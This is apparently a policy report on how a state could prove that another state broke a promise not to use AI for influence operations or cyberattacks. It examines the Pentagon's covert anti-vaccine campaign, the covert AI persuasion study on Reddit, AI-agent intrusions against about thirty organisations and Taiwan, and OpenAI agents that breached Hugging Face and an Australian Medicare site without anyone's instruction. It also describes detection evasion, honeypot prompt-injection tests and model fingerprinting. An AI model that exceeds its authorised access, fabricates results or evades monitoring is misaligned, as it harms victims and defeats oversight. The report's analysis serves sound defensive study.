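Facebook had known about the military's accounts since at least the summer of 2020, when its executives warned the Pentagon that their staff had easily identified them. The Pentagon replied that many of the accounts were for counterterrorism and promised to stop spreading propaganda about Covid-19, but it did not stop. Early in 2021 Facebook complained to the new Biden administration, and that spring the National Security Council ordered an end to all anti-vaccine messages. Reuters still found some from April, and other deceptive posts about Covid-19 from that summer.

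Facebook's staff knew about the deception almost four years before the public did, and they reported it to the US government, which was responsible for it. Reuters does not mention any warning to the Philippine government. The Philippine embassy in Washington did not answer when Reuters asked whether it had known about the campaign.

In the summer of 2022, Twitter and Meta, which owns Facebook, removed two overlapping sets of accounts that promoted American interests. They gave part of the data to independent researchers at Graphika, a company that maps social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory. The resulting report, *Unheard Voice* (2022), covers 146 Twitter accounts, some of which belonged to an open US government programme, and 83 profiles, pages, groups and accounts on Facebook and Instagram. The covert accounts addressed Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arab Middle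 East. None of the regional groups of accounts concerned the Philippines, but Reuters says that the Pentagon was already reviewing some of the accounts.

The researchers sorted the covert accounts by audience and plotted when each group posted. Accounts in three of the four groups posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute. Accounts aimed at Afghanistan and Central Asia also posted at intervals of roughly 15 or 30 minutes. People do not post like this by hand, so the pattern is good evidence of scheduling software and probably of common management, but it does little to identify who managed the accounts.

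The other clues were weaker. Activity usually peaked between noon and 6 p.m. Greenwich time, which is morning and early afternoon in Tampa but also late afternoon and evening in much of Central Asia, when the audience would be online. Facebook listed the administrators of four pages as being in France, though Meta said the network came from the United States. The most direct clue was a Twitter account that posed as a person in Iraq but had earlier claimed to operate on behalf of the US military.

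Twitter named the United States and Britain as the "presumptive countries of origin", and Meta named only the United States. Neither company shared its technical evidence or identified an organisation. Without that evidence, Graphika and the Stanford Internet Observatory could not work out how the covert accounts were related to the open American programme. In November 2022 Meta said it had found links to people associated with the US military, but it did not say that the military had ordered the campaign, which is the third element of proof.

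A restraining state could be just as dependent on platforms based in the assuring state.

The 2022 accounts also used AI-generated faces. Almost anyone could make such pictures by then, so a promise about advanced AI would probably not cover them. The fourth element could therefore be a problem even when everyone agrees that AI was involved.

### What the Pentagon admitted to Manila

Reuters published its investigation on 14 June 2024, and that same day the Pentagon publicly stood by its decision to run the campaign, according to *Pentagon Stands by Secret Anti-Vaccination Disinformation Campaign in Philippines After Reuters Report* (2024). But on 25 June a Philippine foreign ministry official told a Senate committee that the government had still received no formal confirmation or denial, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines seeking U.S. clarification on anti-vax propaganda operation*.

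In a document with the same date, the Pentagon made a fuller admission to the Philippine foreign and defence ministries. It said that it "did message Philippines audiences questioning the safety and efficacy of Sinovac", the Chinese vaccine, and that it had made "some missteps". It also said it had stopped the messaging in August 2021 and had since improved its oversight. Neither government published the document. Its contents became public because Harry Roque, a former spokesman for President Rodrigo Duterte, described it on a podcast, and Reuters' *U.S. told Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024) then confirmed what it said.

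The Pentagon admitted to a campaign but denied responsibility for the best-known examples of it. A spokesman told Reuters that an initial review had found the military "not responsible" for the posts about the Philippines that Reuters had quoted. He would not say whether contractors had written them.

If contractors wrote the posts, an accuser would still have to prove that the military had instructed or controlled them. The Pentagon's own audit found that military leaders had too little control over their contractors. A government could use such a finding to deny responsibility.

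The audit also found that the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, had been careless about hiding where the accounts came from. A more careful contractor might have kept the campaign secret for longer, or permanently. In February 2024 the company won a $493 million contract to keep providing covert influence services to the military.

Senator Imee Marcos, who led the Philippine inquiry, called the campaign "evil, wicked, dangerous, unethical" and asked whether her country had any legal recourse. The Philippines had strong evidence of who was responsible, including a private admission, but much less evidence of how the campaign had affected Filipinos.

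### Why an effect on opinion is harder to prove

Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts, or whether anyone died because of them. By June 2021 only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated, against a target of 70 million, and Duterte was threatening to jail people who refused. But many Filipinos were already wary of vaccination after a scare over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016. Many also distrusted China because of its conduct in the South China Sea, and Sinovac's vaccine had been available only since March.

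An opinion poll would not have settled the matter. Suppose that pollsters had asked 1,200 randomly chosen people before the campaign, and another 1,200 after it, whether they would accept a Chinese vaccine, and that about half said yes each time. The 95 per cent margin of error on the change between the two polls would be

1.96 × √(0.25/1,200 + 0.25/1,200) ≈ 0.04,

or four percentage points. Four per cent of the 70 million people whom the government wanted to vaccinate is 2.8 million. The campaign could have put off a million of them without the polls reliably showing any change.

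Larger polls would reduce the margin of error but would not identify the cause of a change. To do that, researchers would need to compare people who saw the posts with similar people who did not. Only the platforms have records of who saw which posts, and even they cannot track a rumour once people repeat it offline.

There is good reason to suspect that the effect was small. The fake accounts Reuters described had only tens of thousands of followers between them. In the 2022 data, the average tweet got 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19 per cent of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. One of the two videos that went viral was a non-political news clip about an Uzbek farmer who grew fruit in the desert. But people can read a frightening claim about a vaccine and believe it without liking or retweeting it. The campaign probably mattered less than the distrust that already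 existed, but nobody can quantify its effect.

Iran could count the centrifuges Stuxnet broke, but experts still disagreed about how much the attack had delayed its nuclear program. Persuasion may leave nothing comparable to count, so if a non-use assurance prohibited only AI influence operations that changed an election result or a policy, the restraining state would almost never be able to prove a breach. Evidence of who ran the accounts would be enough if the assurance prohibited running them at all.

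### Romania's annulled election

Romanian authorities published their case within days, but people still dispute it two years later. Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence alleging that Russia had promoted him through thousands of social media accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Romania’s top court annulls first round of presidential vote* (2024). Two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024) notes that the same court had decided against annulment on 2 December.

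The court's stated reasons mostly concerned Georgescu's own campaign. *Romania* (2024), by the Polish research institute OSW, reports that the court accused him of using AI and opaque digital methods in breach of electoral law, which denied the other candidates an equal chance, and criticised the lack of transparency in his funding. The court could make findings like these without counting how many voters had changed their minds or proving that Russia was responsible.

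The public evidence about Russia was thin. Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025) argues that the declassified documents held no concrete evidence of Russian state interference, or of any link between Georgescu and Russia. In February 2026 a Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives published TikTok documents it had subpoenaed. bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference* reports that in one of them TikTok said it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" of an alleged coordinated network of 25,000 accounts. The committee had a motive for choosing that document, because it was building a case against European regulation of American speech, but TikTok was better placed than most to look for such a network.

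Nicușor Dan, who won the repeat election in 2025, has not settled the matter. On 27 November 2026 he said that the court had annulled the vote because of undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence, according to Popescu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*. Later that day he added that this did not rule out attempts at interference, according to Popescu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan revine „cu clarificări”*. On 3 December he said that Georgescu had connections with Russia but gave no details, according to Veridica's *Nicuşor Dan spune că are informaţii despre conexiunile lui Călin Georgescu*. A promised official report is to describe the connections, according to Ionescu and Dinu (2026), in *Nicușor Dan*.

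Romania acted before a president took office, whereas the Philippines learned of the vaccine campaign only after the pandemic. But Romania published its intelligence services' conclusions with little evidence that outsiders could check, and then had to defend annulling the election. A restraining state that suspected AI interference in a vote would face the same choice between acting early on such evidence and waiting for better proof. It would have even less time than Romania to decide, since the result might come only days after the first suspicion.

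### A secret test of AI persuasion

The Pentagon's accounts sent the same few messages to everyone. AI makes it easy to write a separate argument for each reader. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested such arguments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view.

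*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the test. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers used AI-run accounts, without saying so, to reply to 1,061 posts, randomly assigning each post to one of three methods. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also saw another model's guesses about the writer's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, based on up to 100 earlier posts and comments. In the third, the researchers used a model they had trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. The reply went up after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes. A researcher checked each reply for harmful content.

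The personalised replies won a delta 18 per cent of the time, the replies based only on the post 17 per cent, and the replies from the specially trained model 9 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for human commenters. The personalised replies also did better than 98 per cent of the forum's most successful members.

These figures probably overstate how persuasive the models were. They cover only 478 posts because the researchers excluded 583 others, more than half of the total, that were later deleted. The Decoder reports 137 deltas from 1,783 AI comments, a rate of under 8 per cent. That lower rate presumably includes comments on deleted posts and follow-up replies, so it is not directly comparable. More importantly, the people on this forum had asked strangers to change their minds. A delta is also easy to give, and nobody checked whether the new opinions lasted. Personalisation made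 almost no difference, which is mildly reassuring about targeted persuasion, although the sample was too small to rule out a useful advantage.

Some of the AI accounts won trust by posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, and its members had not consented to an experiment. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but said that asking first would have made the study impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It declined to block publication, saying the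 risks were minimal and the findings important, but the researchers later decided not to publish.

The forum's members learned of the experiment because the researchers told the moderators afterwards, and the moderators announced it in late April 2025. A state running an influence operation would not disclose it. The researchers reported that, over four months, no member had raised a concern that AI might have written the comments.

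### Detecting AI-written influence

Reddit's automatic spam filters did better than its users, eventually hiding the posts of 21 of the researchers' 34 accounts, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. The filters still missed 38 per cent of the accounts, even though the operator was not trying very hard to make them behave like 34 different people. Spam filters often react to how an account behaves, so this does not show that they recognised AI writing. As with Facebook and the Pentagon, the people being persuaded did not learn what the platform had noticed.

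Text alone is sometimes enough to identify AI writing. In an experiment that Jenna Russell and colleagues published in 2025, five people who often used AI for writing each read 300 English articles and judged whether a person or a model had written them. Their majority verdict was wrong on only one article, even though the researchers had disguised some of the AI text. But they had whole articles to read and knew to look for AI. Forum comments are much shorter, and people reading them are usually thinking about the argument. Detection software has a mixed record. OpenAI released its own detector in January 2023 and withdrew it within six months. In the company's tests, it caught only 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text. Detectors have improved since then, but the models that produce the text have also improved.

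Even a very good detector would be hard to use on a whole population. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million accounts discuss a referendum in a restraining state, and that a foreign government runs 1,000 of them. A detector that caught all 1,000 and wrongly flagged only one in 300 of the rest would also flag 3,330 accounts belonging to ordinary people, more than three-quarters of all the accounts it flagged. Correctly identifying AI-written text would not prove much either, because many citizens now use AI to write what they sincerely think.

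Looking for coordination is usually more promising than looking for AI-generated text. In 2024, Yang and Menczer, who study social media bots, described a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They found it because some accounts had accidentally posted the model's refusals to answer. Text classifiers could not tell the accounts from human ones, but the way the accounts followed and replied to one another showed that they were coordinated.

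AI agents could avoid much of this by posting at irregular times, as the Zurich accounts did, and by giving every persona its own opinions, friends and spelling mistakes. Somebody would still have to set up their accounts and internet connections, so the platforms would keep some of their advantage over outsiders.

The loss of witnesses may matter more. Reuters exposed the Philippine campaign by talking to more than two dozen people, including current and former officials and military contractors. Some had run the campaign, and others had argued against it on video calls. If an assuring state gave the same job to AI agents, only a handful of people might need to know what the agents were doing, so a reporter would have far fewer people to ask.

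## Intrusions run by AI agents: the Claude Code campaign and the Taiwan breach

In September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic discovered that hackers were using its AI agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations. In July 2026 someone used AI agents to break into Taiwanese government systems. An intrusion run by agents may have few human witnesses, but it can leave a lot of written evidence. Who can read that evidence depends largely on where the model ran. Claude is a hosted model, so Anthropic could see what the hackers had asked for and what Claude had done. Investigators have not publicly identified the model behind the Taiwan attack.

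### The campaign on Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets but names none of them. Anthropic confirmed that the hackers broke into a handful of the targets.

A person chose each target and started the attack. Software the hackers had built then divided the job into small tasks for many copies of Claude, which explored the target's network, looked for weaknesses, broke in and sorted the stolen data. People approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to a break-in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours before an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

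Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. That estimate excludes building the software, which people did and which Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called the hardest part. Klein thought the campaign would have needed about ten people without Claude, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

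The hackers went unnoticed until their sustained activity set off Anthropic's monitoring in mid-September. Over the next ten days the company traced the campaign, closed accounts as it found them and warned the organisations affected. Anthropic does not mention any victim that had noticed the attack first. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that Anthropic caught the attack only because it took place on the company's own platform.

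The logs were strong evidence of AI use. At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than a person could type or read them. Claude also received far more data than it produced as text. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model was analysing stolen files itself rather than writing explanations for a human reader.

### Why Anthropic named China

Anthropic's report gives no reasons for calling the hackers a Chinese state-sponsored group, but Klein gave CyberScoop several. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The group mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence that he could not disclose.

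Chinese investigators used similar evidence about office hours and holidays to accuse the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, and it's no stronger here. Claude could have worked through the night, but the hackers probably kept a timetable because people had to start each attack and approve its main steps. A campaign that needed fewer approvals would reveal less about its operators' working day.

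China rejected the accusation, according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). Some American politicians accepted it without qualification. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) refers to a "PRC Cyber Operation" and relies on Anthropic's findings. Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), uses more cautious wording and describes the same operation as a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". This may only be a change of house style, because the report also calls other groups "suspected".

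Security researchers complained that they could not check any of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology companies and research laboratories. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited the company for disclosing the campaign but asked which tasks AI had really accelerated, how often people had stepped in, and how reliable the results had been.

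Private sharing helps the recipients defend themselves, but it does little for a neutral government that has to decide whether to blame China. Even with the indicators, outsiders could not have checked the claim that Claude did most of the work, because the evidence for it is in the logs. Anthropic would have had good reasons not to publish the logs, which presumably contain victims' data and instructions that other hackers could reuse. An independent check is also desirable because Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence, and according to their own report, Claude invented results during the attack.

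Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they could have built a private one. She suspected that they wanted the US government to see what they could do. A simpler explanation is that Claude was the best tool for the job and the hackers hoped to avoid being caught. The risk of exposure evidently does not deter everyone. Other hackers kept using Claude after Anthropic publicised the campaign, including a group whose methods Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage.

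### What Taiwan noticed and what Dream recovered

In July 2026, Taiwan's monitoring units noticed what the Ministry of Digital Affairs called an "abnormal attack" on government agencies. The National Institute of Cyber Security began issuing warnings on 20 July, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026). On 13 August, the ministry announced that the attack had come from overseas and that the hackers had combined manual work with AI agents such as OpenClaw. The ministry said the affected agencies had dealt with the problem, and did not mention China.

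The details come mostly from Dream, an Israeli security company that had published its own account the day before. Dream recovered the agents' workspace, an archive of about 1,400 files, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026). It used these files to reconstruct 12 waves of attacks over about four days in early July, with up to eight agents working at once. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems, got into 85 employees' accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. They also targeted the nuclear safety agency, government IT suppliers and at least seven energy companies, according to Egypt Independent's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026).

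Taiwan therefore established that a hostile act had occurred, and it seems to have done so without Dream's help. It is less clear whether its investigators recognised the AI agents on their own, because the ministry mentioned them publicly only after Dream had. The warnings also began more than a week after the four days that Dream describes, and by then the agents had taken the records.

Some of Dream's figures may depend on the agents' own reports, which can be wrong. In the 2025 campaign, Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The agents in Taiwan were more careful and discarded seven of their own findings as false. Dream could presumably count any stolen records in the archive directly, but only Taiwan could confirm exactly which systems the agents had reached. Dream declined to share its data with Reuters.

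Dream would not name the government the hackers had attacked. A person familiar with the matter told the *Financial Times* it was Taiwan, according to Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*. Neither Dream nor Taiwan named a state as the attacker. The main clue was that the agents' internal status reports were in Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, while material about the target was in Traditional Chinese, which Taiwan uses. Experts told CNN that the instigator, "whether public or private", was very probably linked to China.

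The language of private working notes is somewhat better evidence than the language of a code comment that the attackers expected their victims to find. But a language model can write in either script, so someone framing China could easily have faked this evidence. Even if the notes are genuine, they don't show whether their author worked for the Chinese government, a contractor or a criminal group.

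The ministry described the attack as a mixture of human and AI work, although several reports called it fully autonomous. Cris Thomas, a researcher at the security company Semgrep, said someone still had to choose the target and set the objective. The agents' notes might record the objective but not who set it.

### Google's Russian-language server

In another case, the attackers mistakenly left a server accessible on the internet, according to Le Fil IA's *Google a découvert des agents IA pirates à l'assaut de plusieurs sites* (2026). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes the operation. Google's analysts believe this was the first attack that AI ran from beginning to end without human involvement. The system studied newly published software patches, worked out which flaws they fixed, and attacked websites that had not yet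 installed them. The stolen data on the server appeared to come mainly from French media, entertainment and education sites.

Google said that the hackers spoke Russian but did not name a group or a state. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google based this conclusion on Russian comments in the code. One comment was an instruction to enter access keys in a particular file and not in a chat, which sounds like an AI coding assistant instructing its user. If so, the comments are probably in Russian because the user wrote to the assistant in Russian. That is still a clue, but it doesn't reveal the user's nationality or employer, since many people outside Russia speak Russian.

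Google also found that these tools gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces, which makes a victim more likely to notice them. A state that is willing to wait may be harder to notice. The group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its tools, and to rebuild the tools until they went undetected. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a study of how to detect AI agents, expect that agents will be able to vary their behaviour enough to avoid triggering an alarm. Criminals attacking thousands of websites can accept being noticed by most of them, but an assuring state would have much more to lose from one discovery and would probably use its agents more quietly.

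### Who holds the records

The provider of a hosted model may see hackers' preparations, their failures and their attacks on other victims, while a victim sees only what happened on its own network. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and found 13,873 actions involving 482 different techniques.

However, these records may not last. Anthropic requires queries to its Fable model to be kept for 30 days so that it can detect misuse, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*. Albania's intruders revealed themselves about 14 months after they broke in, so a provider that deleted its records after 30 days would have erased any record of the break-in more than a year earlier. The records might survive if the provider was already suspicious of the account.

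Open-weight models leave no such records with their developers. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that Dream could not determine which model the Taiwan attackers had used. Identifying the agent software did not help, because the two open-source frameworks involved, OpenClaw and Hermes, can run with different models. Lee also argues that Chinese AI companies do not report criminal misuse of their models, so a hosted model may be little better for investigators if its provider does not report misuse.

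Attackers can also divide their work among several models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues note that attackers used both Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 against the Mexican government, and the system that Google found combined leading commercial models with others that the hackers ran themselves. Each provider then sees only some of the requests, which may look harmless without the rest.

When the provider has no useful records, the attackers may have some. Agents often write down what they have done so that they can continue a long job later. Claude documented the 2025 campaign throughout, which made it easy to resume work after an interruption or hand it to another operator. Human hackers could keep equally good notes, but most probably wouldn't bother. The Taiwan archive is useful for the same reason, although investigators can't rely on attackers to leave such records where someone can find them.

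An archive also needs checking, because a forger with a language model could produce hundreds of convincing status reports. Investigators could compare the times and commands in the files with the victim's network records, which a forger who had never been inside the network would find hard to match. But the real attacker could change the language of the notes, and the times and commands would still match.

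The most worrying possibility for a restraining state is that the assuring state's armed forces run a model on their own servers. Only the assuring state would then have the activity logs, so an outside investigator would face much the same problem as in an attack with an open-weight model.

### Detecting an AI agent from inside the victim's network

Without logs or a recovered archive, investigators have to infer AI use from what the intruder did. CNAS points out that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used new AI capabilities or conventional methods.

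Speed alone shows only that an attack was automated, since ordinary programs have tried thousands of passwords a minute for decades. Speed combined with judgment is stronger evidence of an AI agent. For example, an intruder that works out what an unfamiliar error message means and tries a sensible alternative two seconds later is reacting faster than a person could, to a message that a simple program could not understand. Mittelsteadt and colleagues add that pauses at important decisions may suggest that someone is reviewing the agent's work.

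The volume of skilled work can also suggest AI. Eight agents trying different approaches at the same time leave a different pattern from one hacker working through a list, though a large enough team could leave a similar one. Volume is therefore stronger evidence when investigators can rule out a large team, which is difficult if the suspect is a powerful state.

An AI's mistakes may be more distinctive. A model that invents passwords, for example, will try to log in with details that never existed. After developers repaired two flaws in PHP, a widely used web programming language, on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and were probably AI-generated. But this clue is becoming less reliable as models improve. Part of the evidence Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite is the experience of curl, a common tool for transferring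 data. False AI-written reports of security flaws were a serious nuisance for projects like curl in 2025, but the problem seemed to have gone by 2026. A state with the best models would probably make the fewest such errors.

Investigators can also test whether an intruder is an AI agent by setting up a honeypot, a decoy system that looks worth attacking. It has no legitimate users, so any visit is suspicious. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, adapted a honeypot to detect agents by hiding instructions to run an unusual command in the text that visitors saw. A human hacker would have no reason to obey, and a simple program would not understand the request, but a language model might follow it as part of its task. The researchers also timed the replies, because agents respond much faster than people.

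By early 2026 the decoy had recorded more than 21 million connection attempts. Fourteen visitors looked like AI agents, and both tests confirmed three of them, according to Mittelsteadt and colleagues. These counts are weak evidence that agents were then a tiny share of attackers, because the decoy was on the open internet, where it mostly attracted random scanning. Hackers using expensive models against chosen government targets had little reason to visit it. The tests could also miss an agent that ignored the hidden instructions, and they were not designed to catch people who had help from AI.

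Decoys inside a government's own network would be more relevant to a non-use assurance. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in twenty systems on the network is a decoy and an intruder chooses systems at random. The chance that an intruder who tries n systems will meet at least one decoy is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

For three systems this is about 14 per cent, and for 21, the number the agents mapped in Taiwan, it is about 66 per cent. An agent that explores widely is thus more likely to give itself away than a patient person with a short list of targets. But a good agent might learn to recognise decoys, and the assuring state would probably have the best agents.

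A positive result would persuade the restraining state more than anyone else. The victim owns the decoy and its records, so a sceptic could say the victim invented the visit. The state could reduce this problem by letting a trusted outside laboratory run some of the decoys and receive the records directly.

### Identifying the model

If a promise covered only certain models, showing that an intruder was an AI agent would not be enough to prove a breach. Researchers have had considerable success telling models apart under controlled conditions. In *LLMmap* (2024), Dario Pasquini and colleagues sent carefully chosen questions to AI applications and compared the answers with those of known models. They distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95 per cent accuracy after as few as eight questions.

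Classifiers can also identify which model wrote a piece of code. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* describes one that identified the source of C programs with 95.4 per cent accuracy when choosing among five models. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* reports 95.8 per cent accuracy with five models but 88.5 per cent with twenty. A drop is to be expected, since a longer list usually includes more models that write similar code.

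These results do not transfer easily to a real intrusion. Investigators can't normally ask the intruder eight questions, although a decoy might let them try. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say nobody has demonstrated model identification inside a decoy. The agent's text may be too short, mixed with commands, or altered by other software before investigators see it.

A more basic problem with the accuracy figures is that the true source was on the classifier's list in both code experiments. A restraining state would need samples from every model that an attacker might have used, including unreleased ones. If the assuring state used a secret military model, a classifier limited to public models would always be wrong. A better classifier could answer "none of these", but that answer would also fit a modified open-weight model that anyone could have made.

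### From a model to a state

Identifying the model with certainty would still not establish the second and third elements of proof. If a victim of the 2025 campaign had known only that the attacker used Claude, the evidence would have pointed to an American product, although the suspected user was China.

Account records can help narrow this down, but they can also be misleading. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group had stolen one organisation's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. The provider's records would have listed the key's owner as the customer. An assuring state could use a stolen key in the same way, or claim that one of its own keys had been stolen.

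Users do not always know which model they are using. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) reports Anthropic's allegation that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. One of those customers was probably connected to the Chinese military. A hacker who thought they were using a Chinese model might therefore leave traces of an American one, and Anthropic's records might show the Chinese company as the user instead of the hacker.

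Technical skill, which investigators used to treat as a sign of state backing, is now weak evidence of it. Anthropic found that a lone activist, criminal groups and a state espionage operator had each used AI to run campaigns that would have required many specialists a year earlier. Two Chinese undergraduates built an automated system that found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. An attack may also occur without any person intending it. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked the AI development platform Hugging Face in an incident that did not appear to have a specific target.

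Identifying the model used in an intrusion would be the strongest evidence against the assuring state if only that state had the model. If investigators could show that an intruder was using a system found only on the state's military servers, the state could plausibly deny involvement only by claiming theft. But outsiders are least likely to have a sample of such a model for comparison.

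## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare: when the developer holds the records

In June and July 2026, AI agents that the American company OpenAI was training and testing got into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also got into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do either. Neither case broke a promise, since no state had made one, but both show how much a victim can find out when only the developer has the model and a full record of what it did.

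### What Hugging Face knew

The attack on Hugging Face peaked between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing servers, stole passwords and access keys, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They went from access to one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

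Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, reports that the company had detected the intrusion earlier that week, closed the flaws the attackers had used and rebuilt the affected machines. It does not say exactly when the company contained the intrusion, but this must have been within about three days of the end of the attack.

Hugging Face had better evidence than all but a few victims have. It had recorded more than 17,000 events, and AI models helped it reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. The attackers carried out thousands of small actions from many short-lived computing environments and kept moving their control channel between public services. Hugging Face concluded that an AI agent system had run the attack from start to finish.

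Hugging Face reported the attack to the police without knowing who was running the agents or which model they used. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. Both guesses were wrong. Most of the attack was carried out by a research prototype that only a few OpenAI employees used and that the company never meant to release, so no outsider had a sample of it for comparison.

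Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the evidence inside the company. The problem would be worse for a restraining state. The assuring state's hosted models could block its requests in the same way, and using them would mean sending its evidence to the country it suspects.

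### How the two companies matched their evidence

On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The records of what its agents had done were on its own systems, but it had not yet connected them to the attack.

Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems. Its staff stopped the tests and began to examine files that the agents had stored in an outside account. On 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had taken them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI realised it was responsible. Hugging Face added that it had found the same outside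 account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Hugging Face had a clue that pointed to OpenAI, the name of a server, but OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face found it or how it interpreted it. An attacker trying to frame OpenAI could have planted the name, just as the Olympic attackers planted a header. The matching passwords were much harder to explain away, because OpenAI had found them in its own investigation and Hugging Face had seen an attacker take them.

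But Hugging Face could make that comparison only because OpenAI contacted it. A developer that wanted to hide its role would have cancelled its own access and said nothing. The police might eventually have traced the server's name to OpenAI, but a restraining state's police cannot search a company in the assuring state.

The delay also shows that a denial can be sincere but wrong. If someone had asked OpenAI's leaders on 17 July whether their agents had attacked Hugging Face, they would presumably have said no, even though a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity from the same kind of test on 27 June. The staff on call had advised that there was no need to stop it. An assuring state's leaders could likewise deny a breach in good faith while unread evidence of it was stored on a server in their own country.

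Even though both companies were cooperating, their first accounts differed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI described stolen passwords and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. OpenAI's August report reconciles the two accounts, since the agents used both methods. Hostile governments could have argued over such a discrepancy for years.

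### What Canberra learned, and when

The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, whereas Hugging Face discovered the intrusion into its systems itself. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November.

At around four or five in the morning on 19 June, Australian eastern time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then accessed the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

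Nobody in the Australian government seems to have noticed OpenAI's agent entering and leaving the Medicare portal. Five weeks later, on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence agency, published a notice about the attack on Hugging Face.

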